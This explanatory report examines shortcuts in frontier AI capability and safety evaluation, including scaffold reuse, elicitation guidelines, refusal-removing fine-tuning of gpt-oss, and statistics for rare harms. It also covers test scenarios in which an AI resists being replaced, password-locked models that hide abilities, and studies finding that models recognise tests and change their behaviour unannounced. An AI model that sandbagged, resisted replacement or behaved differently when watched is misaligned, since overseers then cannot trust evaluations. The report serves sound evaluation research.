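An evaluator in a hurry will reuse the prompt, tools and scaffold from the last model and skip further work to draw out the new model's abilities. If this leads to an error, it will probably be a failure to detect something the model can do. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation.

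### Reusing a setup built for an older model

When METR evaluated a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, it spent about one working day on elicitation for each, and it acknowledged that other scaffolds might have drawn out much more ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR had spent two to three weeks of engineering time on elicitation for two of the models in its original time-horizon study. Reusing a scaffold saves most of that work and keeps scores comparable across models.

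The risk is that a new model will behave differently from earlier ones and need a new scaffold. METR developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, which had trouble using tools and responding to feedback. A few days of work substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent. An evaluator with no time to build a new scaffold would have recorded the trouble as a lack of ability. In its 2024 evaluation, METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

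Developers now also tune their models to work with their own scaffolds. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that a model that fails in a capable public scaffold may therefore succeed in the developer's private one. METR checked for this in February 2026 by running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in both Triframe and OpenAI's Codex. It recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, effectively a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

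METR detected no loss in performance from reusing a general scaffold with those two models. But the company scaffolds are usually used with a person checking in on the agent, and METR ran them without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

Starace found much larger differences. He ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points when Starace left out runs that a software defect had broken, and by 14 points when he counted them as failures. For GPT-5.5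 the difference was only 6 points. Opus also gained more from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

Not all of this is due to the scaffolds. The ReAct version had different web tools from the other two, contrary to Starace's plan. He also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, so a scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have replaced reasoning that evaluators would normally leave on. The 28 points are better evidence of how much ability evaluators can miss by using a default setup unchanged than of the effect of any particular scaffold design.

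That also helps to reconcile the two studies. METR's scaffolds had been through years of use on similar tasks, while Starace's baseline was an unmodified default. An evaluator can somewhat reduce the risk of relying on a poor scaffold by trying a second one on a few tasks and keeping the better one. The better choice can depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A better scaffold doesn't always need more computing. In Starace's study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the plan-first scaffold was the cheapest combination and the most accurate on the harder questions.

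The scaffold matters less in some tests of behaviour. In Gringras's study of six models, cited by Starace, scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

Outside evaluators can also save work by asking the developer whether its staff have gotten better results from the model. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities. This takes little effort, but the reliability of the conclusion then depends on the developer's answer.

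### Crediting a model for failures that are easy to fix

In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring evaluators to do all of it. Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They make sure that the model follows instructions and uses tools properly, and give it the best scaffold available, with a command line and some way to manage long tasks. Then they run it on a set of practice tasks, read through the failures and sort them into three kinds:

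- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. A bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, for example, or can't make use of what it learned earlier in the task.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and may do harm on others. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

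Deciding which of a model's bad habits are spurious takes judgement. METR's guidelines treat a habit as spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it recurs and usually causes errors in the same direction.

The evaluators work on all three kinds, but may stop if new causes of failure keep appearing after they have addressed the five most important. Then they run the model on the actual test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. Evaluators can treat tradeoffs like spurious failures, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain as failures.

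Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and half of its 60 failures are spurious. Counting those 30 as successes raises the score from 40% to 70%. But a model that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. If the evaluators correct the mistakes and only 12 of the 30 runs then succeed, the score is 52%. A capability threshold of 60% would lie between the two estimates. Counting spurious failures as successes is the quickest option and the one most likely to raise a false alarm.

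The figure of 12 in 30 comes from METR's trial of the method on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. It then picked ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Each time this happened, METR rewound the run and sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Half of the others failed because the model got stuck repeating itself.

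Ten runs are too few for a reliable conversion rate, and METR had chosen a type of mistake that was easy to correct. Some of the ten might also have succeeded on a plain retry. Still, the trial showed that a failure labeled spurious doesn't always become a success once the mistake is corrected. METR had a similar experience with other early models, where about half of the issues it called spurious could be fixed with little effort. The estimate can also be too low, because a failure counts as real when nobody sees an obvious fix, and a better-funded team might find one.

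METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It suggested testing the recommended procedure on a model trained to show its full abilities only when given a password. If the procedure works, the model's final score should be the same as it would have been without that training.

Newer work uses a similar idea. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* reviews studies that let people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In both cases somebody has to read the logs, so reading replaces some of the engineering. A light protocol that reports only a success rate omits the reading too, so nobody can tell how many of the failures were spurious.

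### What worst-case fine-tuning found

The fullest published before-and-after comparison concerns gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, so testing only the released version would miss what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained some of these to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with the original, other open models and OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields.

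In biology, the difference was large on some tests. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version surpassed the human expert baseline of about 20%. Without a version that complied, evaluators would have learned nothing from this test about what the model knew. The fine-tuned model fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by a single point on one of the four main biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three.

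Fine-tuning made little difference in hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed all the simulated networks unless it received hints. None of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. They explain the contrast with biology by noting that most of the gain there came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and even after fine-tuning, browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time.

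This suggests that biology assessments could be cheaper. Testing a helpful-only version with web access would probably have revealed most of the abilities that the specialised training did, at least for a model with as much general training as gpt-oss.

The hacking result is less conclusive. Many runs failed because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon. Under METR's guidelines, giving up with plenty of tokens left counts as a spurious failure, so an evaluator following them would have credited the model for some of these runs. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones have improved hacking performance in other studies. Expensive training therefore did not make up for the limited effort put into scaffolding, another part of elicitation.

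According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. For this model, the extra work changed individual scores a great deal but did not change the verdict. Nobody could have known that from the released model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models that they had not fine-tuned, so its lead over them may be smaller than it looks.

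### How much elicitation the threat calls for

A developer could object that heavy elicitation measures abilities no user will reach. People who use a model through a website can't retrain it, and few will spend weeks building a scaffold. It could raise false alarms and delay a model that is harmless in practice.

The objection is weakest for open models. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models are publicly available, so even an attacker with no budget can get past the refusals. The developer also has no meaningful way to intervene if later scaffolds make a released model more dangerous, because it can't take the weights back. Worst-case fine-tuning is a sensible standard for open models, but most developers and outside evaluators can't afford it. A smaller developer could at least test a version without refusals and ask outsiders to review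 its reasoning about what it couldn't test. The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss study took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning.

If a model stays on the developer's servers, the objection is stronger against fine-tuning than against better prompts and scaffolds. Anyone with API access to the model can build scaffolds for it, and with enough users, someone is likely to find a setup that the evaluators missed. METR's guidelines add that thieves or the developer's own staff could modify a model even if the public can't. Fine-tuning therefore still matters if the weights are poorly protected and the assessment covers a well-funded attacker.

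OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for elicitation with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model with almost no safety refusals. It also calls for fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights, so the elicitation required depends roughly on access to the model. It treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

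To find out whether a novice could get dangerous help from the ordinary product, the evaluator should test it with its refusals in place and let people try to get around them. Testing the model with a specialised scaffold would reveal little about this. But the result of the product test wouldn't apply to a skilled attacker using the same model, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the safeguards or somebody published a new way past them.

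## Fewer test items and the problem of rare behaviour

Evaluators can also save work by using fewer test items. Cutting a test from 500 items to 50 removes nine tenths of the running and grading, which leaves more money for elicitation on the remaining items. The smaller test gives a less precise estimate of an average, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can solve. Both tests would probably miss a behaviour that occurs only once in 10,000 uses.

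### How precise an average is

Suppose the items are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and the model solves a share *p* of the *n* items in the test. The *standard error* estimates how far this share typically lies from the share the model would solve in the whole pool:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. If a model solves 60% of the items, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points with 50 items and 2.2 points with 500. The interval runs from 46% to 74% in the small test and from 56% to 64% in the large one. A capability threshold of 50% lies inside the small test's interval but below the large test's, so only the large test shows that the model has crossed it. If the threshold were 20%, 50 items would be enough. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many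 items.

The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which describes averages of large samples well. The distribution works badly for small samples with scores near 0% or 100%, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities are often near zero. If a model fails all 50 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluators were certain that the model could never succeed. If it solves one item, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. The Wilson score interval, a better method for small samples, gives 0.4% to 10.5% for the same result. The upper end matters most because it indicates how capable the model might be, and the usual formula puts it far too low.

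Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with known true scores. With 100 items, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian calculation came close to 95% at every size. Both take a few lines of code, so evaluators save little effort by using the CLT.

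Comparing two models takes many more test items than measuring one. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of harmful answers has fallen from 1% to 0.5% in a new version. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, they would have only a 23% chance. Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them.

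#### Related items count for less

The formula for the standard error also assumes that each item adds independent information. Many tests contain families of related items, such as ten questions about one passage or 25 rewordings of one request, and a model that gets one right will tend to get the others right too. A standard correction divides the number of items by a *design effect*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

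Here *m* is the number of items in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 500 items in 20 families of 25, a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of items to 147. The interval around a score of 60% widens from about 4 percentage points on either side to about 8. If all the items in a family always had the same result, the 500 items would provide only as much information as 20 independent items.

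This suggests shortening a test by cutting items from every family rather than dropping whole families. Suppose evaluators can run only 100 of the 500 items. Under the formula, keeping five items from each of the 20 families gives an effective sample of 71, while keeping four whole families gives 29. The correction is approximate, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for related items still produced intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the families was reliable at every test size they tried.

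Answers to the same prompt are also related. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful answer. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers. From the card, readers can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. The card doesn't include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often users would encounter one.

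### What a clean result rules out

When evaluators look for a rare behaviour, the usual result is that they see none. As with repeated attempts at one task, if a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

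$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if a behaviour doesn't occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal 1983 discussion of the problem, in which they stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

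If a behaviour doesn't appear in 300 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 3% chance of appearing in those 300 trials, but it would appear about 100 times in a million uses. Evaluators would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The table gives the chance that a test finds no instance of the behaviour, given the behaviour's true rate and the number of independent trials. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest test set that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

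| True rate | 300 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A small test is enough to detect common harms. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 300 prompts will almost always reveal it, and 2,100 add little except a better estimate of the rate. But no affordable number of prompts is enough when the harm is very rare. Suppose, as Kaur does, that one model misbehaves half as often as another. If the worse model misbehaves less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 answers, then seeing 100,000 answers without misbehaviour changes the odds of which model is being tested by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes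 that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

One alternative is a test that provokes the behaviour more often. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is about as strong a sign that the model is acceptable as 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed set of prompts. This assumes that each prompt has a one-in-1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer from a dangerous model and a one-in-2,000 chance from an acceptable one. Kaur invented these rates, and evaluators would have to measure the real ones on models known to show the behaviour.

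The rule of three also holds only for situations like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of wording, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Finding no failures on these benchmarks therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use without a further argument that the prompts and ordinary queries are alike. The prompts might still resemble real attacks, but a sample of ordinary queries can't show whether they do.

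Published results often leave out what readers need to apply the rule. A score of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 14% if it comes from 20 trials, but only 0.15% if it comes from 2,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero events if the number of trials and the rounding rule are missing. In the developers' documents it examines, Anthropic counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. Such counts can't be used directly in the formula. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials.

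### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Large simulations of real use have the same difficulty. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how often behaviours would occur on realistic prompts, loses resolution when events are rare enough. One way to estimate the frequency of rarer behaviours is to extrapolate from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic staff, used a few hundred prompts to forecast what would happen with tens of thousands.

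Their method gets more information out of each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model misbehaves in response. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and another may have a probability of one in a million. Evaluators can estimate this number by sampling many answers. They can also calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's outputs, which takes much less computation.

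Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the more prompts users send, the higher the maximum is likely to be. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

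$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

They fit the constants *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

The exponent of the elicitation probability therefore shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if that pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach about 10^(−2.7), or 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will reach about 10^(−1.8), or 1 in 60. A user who found that last prompt would have a fair chance of getting the harmful answer after a few dozen tries, even though the test of 1,000 prompts probably produced no harmful answers.

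#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the forecasts with the actual maximum. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

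When forecasts were extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but forecasts this accurate can usually be used to distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in 1,000, because the two differ by a factor of a million.

The forecasts that missed were often very wrong. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of several thousand. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction because it understates the risk. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, not just the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time.

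These results used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each answer for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

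Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that what a model picks from two written options may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

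#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate this by sampling from past use, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and users find new purposes for new models. The fitted line also depends on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. If the model misbehaves only in response to a trigger unlike anything in the sample, the ten highest scores contain no sign of it. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold. They had no way to test a millionfold extrapolation, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion.

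The forecasts need fewer prompts but not necessarily less computing. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used *importance sampling* to reduce the number of runs needed. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The average of these weights over all the samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

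The method's estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on small open models that answered single questions without extended reasoning. It also depends on an AI grader to recognise harm.

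Experiments by Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test with one answer per question can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. When they took only the model's most likely answer, each model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, also often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 19% chance of answering the most effective of 25 rewordings. Evaluators who shorten a test by keeping one wording of each request can therefore get a clean result by luck.

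Angell and colleagues then used their estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test because there were only about twice as many unseen requests as seen ones, and both groups contained rewordings of the same questions.

### Predicting a full score from a few items

If many earlier models have taken the whole test, evaluators can also run a new model on a few items and use the earlier results to predict its average score on the full test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut safety benchmarks to about ten items this way. They used item response theory, which describes each item by its difficulty and by how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

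*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, using item-by-item results from at least 84 models on each. Each method used a new model's results on only 50 items. In one experiment, the "new" models were a random quarter of all the models, so they resembled the rest. In the other, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

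| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models better than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Plain average of 100 random items | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 50 random items with a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random selections, with a regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Predictions corrected by the 50 results | 3.3 | 4.0 |

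When the models being tested were similar to earlier ones, selecting items carefully made little difference. Picking 50 items at random and predicting the full score with a regression fitted to earlier models' results worked better than most of the elaborate methods. When the models being tested were better than the earlier ones, the same regression's error was about three times that of a plain average.

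A regression gives no weight to items that every earlier model failed, because they can't help explain the differences between those models. Yet a more capable model would show new abilities on those items. The regression used here also pulls its predictions towards the scores of earlier models, so it will probably underestimate a much stronger one. In a test of a dangerous ability, underestimating the model would mean missing the risk.

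Not every method failed so badly. The one based on item response theory lost its advantage over a plain average but wasn't meaningfully worse. Only one method, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other fields, still beat a plain average of 50 items. It predicts the new model's result on every item, then uses the 50 actual results to correct the average prediction. This reduced the error only slightly, from 4.6 points to 4.0, and running 100 random items did better. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the random sample beats every method even when the models are similar, but their own averages don't support this, since the regression had a smaller error with 50 items than the plain average had with 100.

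The second experiment was deliberately harsh, because a developer normally has results from its last few models, and a new model is seldom as far ahead of those as the top 30% of models are ahead of the bottom half. But a missed danger would matter most when there is a large jump in ability.

Newer methods try to depend less on earlier models' results or to get more information from each answer. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) calls it a fragile assumption that future models will fail in the same ways as past ones. Its method uses an AI model to rate each item on 16 mental demands, such as logical reasoning, and then selects a varied set. Using 0.25% of the items on a public leaderboard, the method predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2%. It could suit a new or confidential test that few models have taken.

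*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict a model's benchmark score by comparing the content of its answers with that of other models' answers, even when the models have answered different questions. With one question per task, combining this method with others cut the average error on 18 tasks from 0.29 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight questions, the combination cut the error only from 0.09 to 0.07, and the new method alone did worse than a plain average. Prediction therefore helps most when evaluators have almost no data, but an error of 0.13 is still too large for most decisions about a threshold.

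### Skipping whole benchmarks

Some researchers go further and predict scores on benchmarks that nobody has run on the new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23% of the possible combinations. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in scores. One reflects general capability and the other a leaning towards some fields over others. Their program, BenchPress, estimates these numbers from the scores a model already has and uses them to predict the missing ones.

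When half of each model's known scores were hidden, the predictions had a median error of 4.6 points. The error was 3.93 points when the only known scores came from five well-chosen benchmarks, and 4.55 when they came from five cheap ones. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions put the models in the right order 92% of the time. That may be enough for a developer comparing many versions of a model during training.

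The test most relevant to risk assessment used 27 models that were new to BenchPress. For each one, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier and received a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Unlike the regressions in Zhang and colleagues' harsher experiment, BenchPress remained useful for newer models, perhaps because it could learn from their immediate predecessors. Its predictions for the newest third of the models got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos restricted it to learning from the oldest third.

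These figures look better than they should because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 published scores and BenchPress receives ten of them, the median of all 30 errors is about the fifth or sixth smallest of the 20 real errors. The 3.93 figure has a further advantage because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose its five benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted. A median also shows little about the worst errors, and they report that a few predictions were far off.

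Zeng and Papailiopoulos say BenchPress's predictions are more reliable when many models have taken the benchmark, another benchmark tracks it closely, and the collection includes recent models with a similar profile. BenchPress isn't reliable for a model unlike any other in the collection. A second program estimates the risk of error for each prediction, and the median error was only 1.83 points among the 20% of predictions it rated safest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also stress that a predictable benchmark is still useful to run, because the results can show where a model fails and whether it was trained on the questions.

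Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, considers a smaller version of the BenchPress collection too sparse to estimate well how benchmarks relate to one another, because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Smola used 11 collections to test ways of choosing which benchmarks to run. The best methods picked benchmarks whose scores help predict many others, so they tend to leave out a benchmark that resembles no other.

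That makes sense if the aim is to predict as many scores as possible. In a risk assessment, a test of help with pathogens may resemble no other test, in which case its result can't be inferred from scores in mathematics and coding. Evaluators would have to run it even if the selection method left it out. They can more safely skip a benchmark that others predict well, if the predicted score is far from any threshold. The typical error is about five points and some errors are much larger, so a prediction of 45% can't show that a model is below a threshold of 50%.

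## Templated scenarios and automated red-teaming

Evaluators can also save time by writing test items from templates. A test of misaligned behaviour needs a believable setting, so somebody has to invent the company, its files, its staff and the model's task. With a template, evaluators do this once and then change the details. In one template, an AI assistant is doing a routine job at a company when it learns that its managers plan to replace it and that it could stop them. Ten companies and ten jobs turn this template into 100 tests, and ten such templates make 1,000.

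### A thousand tests of ten situations

A model that resists replacement at a bank will probably resist it at a hospital too. In the extreme case, all 100 variants of a pattern give the same result. If the model misbehaves in three of the ten patterns, its score is 30%, and the usual formula for 1,000 independent tests gives a 95% interval of 27% to 33%. But the evaluators have tested only ten distinct situations, and the 95% Wilson interval for three out of ten is 11% to 60%.

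The difference is even greater when the model passes every test. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent tests with no failures would rule out a failure rate above 0.3%. Ten situations with no failures rule out only rates above 26%. If 5% of all situations bring out the bad behaviour, ten patterns picked at random will miss it 60% of the time. A hundred patterns with ten variants each take the same number of runs and miss it 0.6% of the time.

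Real variants are rarely perfect copies of one another. Under the correction for related items, 1,000 tests in families of 100 provide as much information as about 20 independent tests if the correlation within a family is 0.5, and about 92 if it is 0.1. The correlation depends on what the slots change. A new company name probably makes little difference, but Angell and colleagues found that new wording can make a large one.

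These calculations also assume that the patterns are a random sample of situations. In practice, evaluators write the patterns they think of, and a team that overlooks a kind of situation in its first pattern may overlook it in the other nine.

### How models recognise tests

Scenarios built from the same template also have the same artificial features, such as a convenient secret in the first file the model opens. A model that recognises these features may behave differently than it would in real use.

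Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The technology news site The Decoder reports that most of the models overestimated their own accuracy and that newer models were no better at estimating it.

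Models have since recognised some common tests very easily. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI collected real users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and transcripts of the same model taking several well-known tests. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation or transcript was a test. They also used AI monitors to search the original model's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how others would oversee or grade it. The replayed conversations in the table are real ones for which the model wrote a new reply.

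| Source of the conversation | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The copies identified tests largely by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions and requests to save the answer under a particular file name. Evaluators could easily remove some of these. The table also shows that a model's stated suspicions are a poor measure of what it could recognise. The model mentioned being tested in only 1.2% of the cheating tests, though its copies identified all of them. A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily notice one unprompted, so the share it noticed could be anywhere from 1.2%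 to 100%. Anthropic's researchers have also found signs in a Mythos model's internal activity that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

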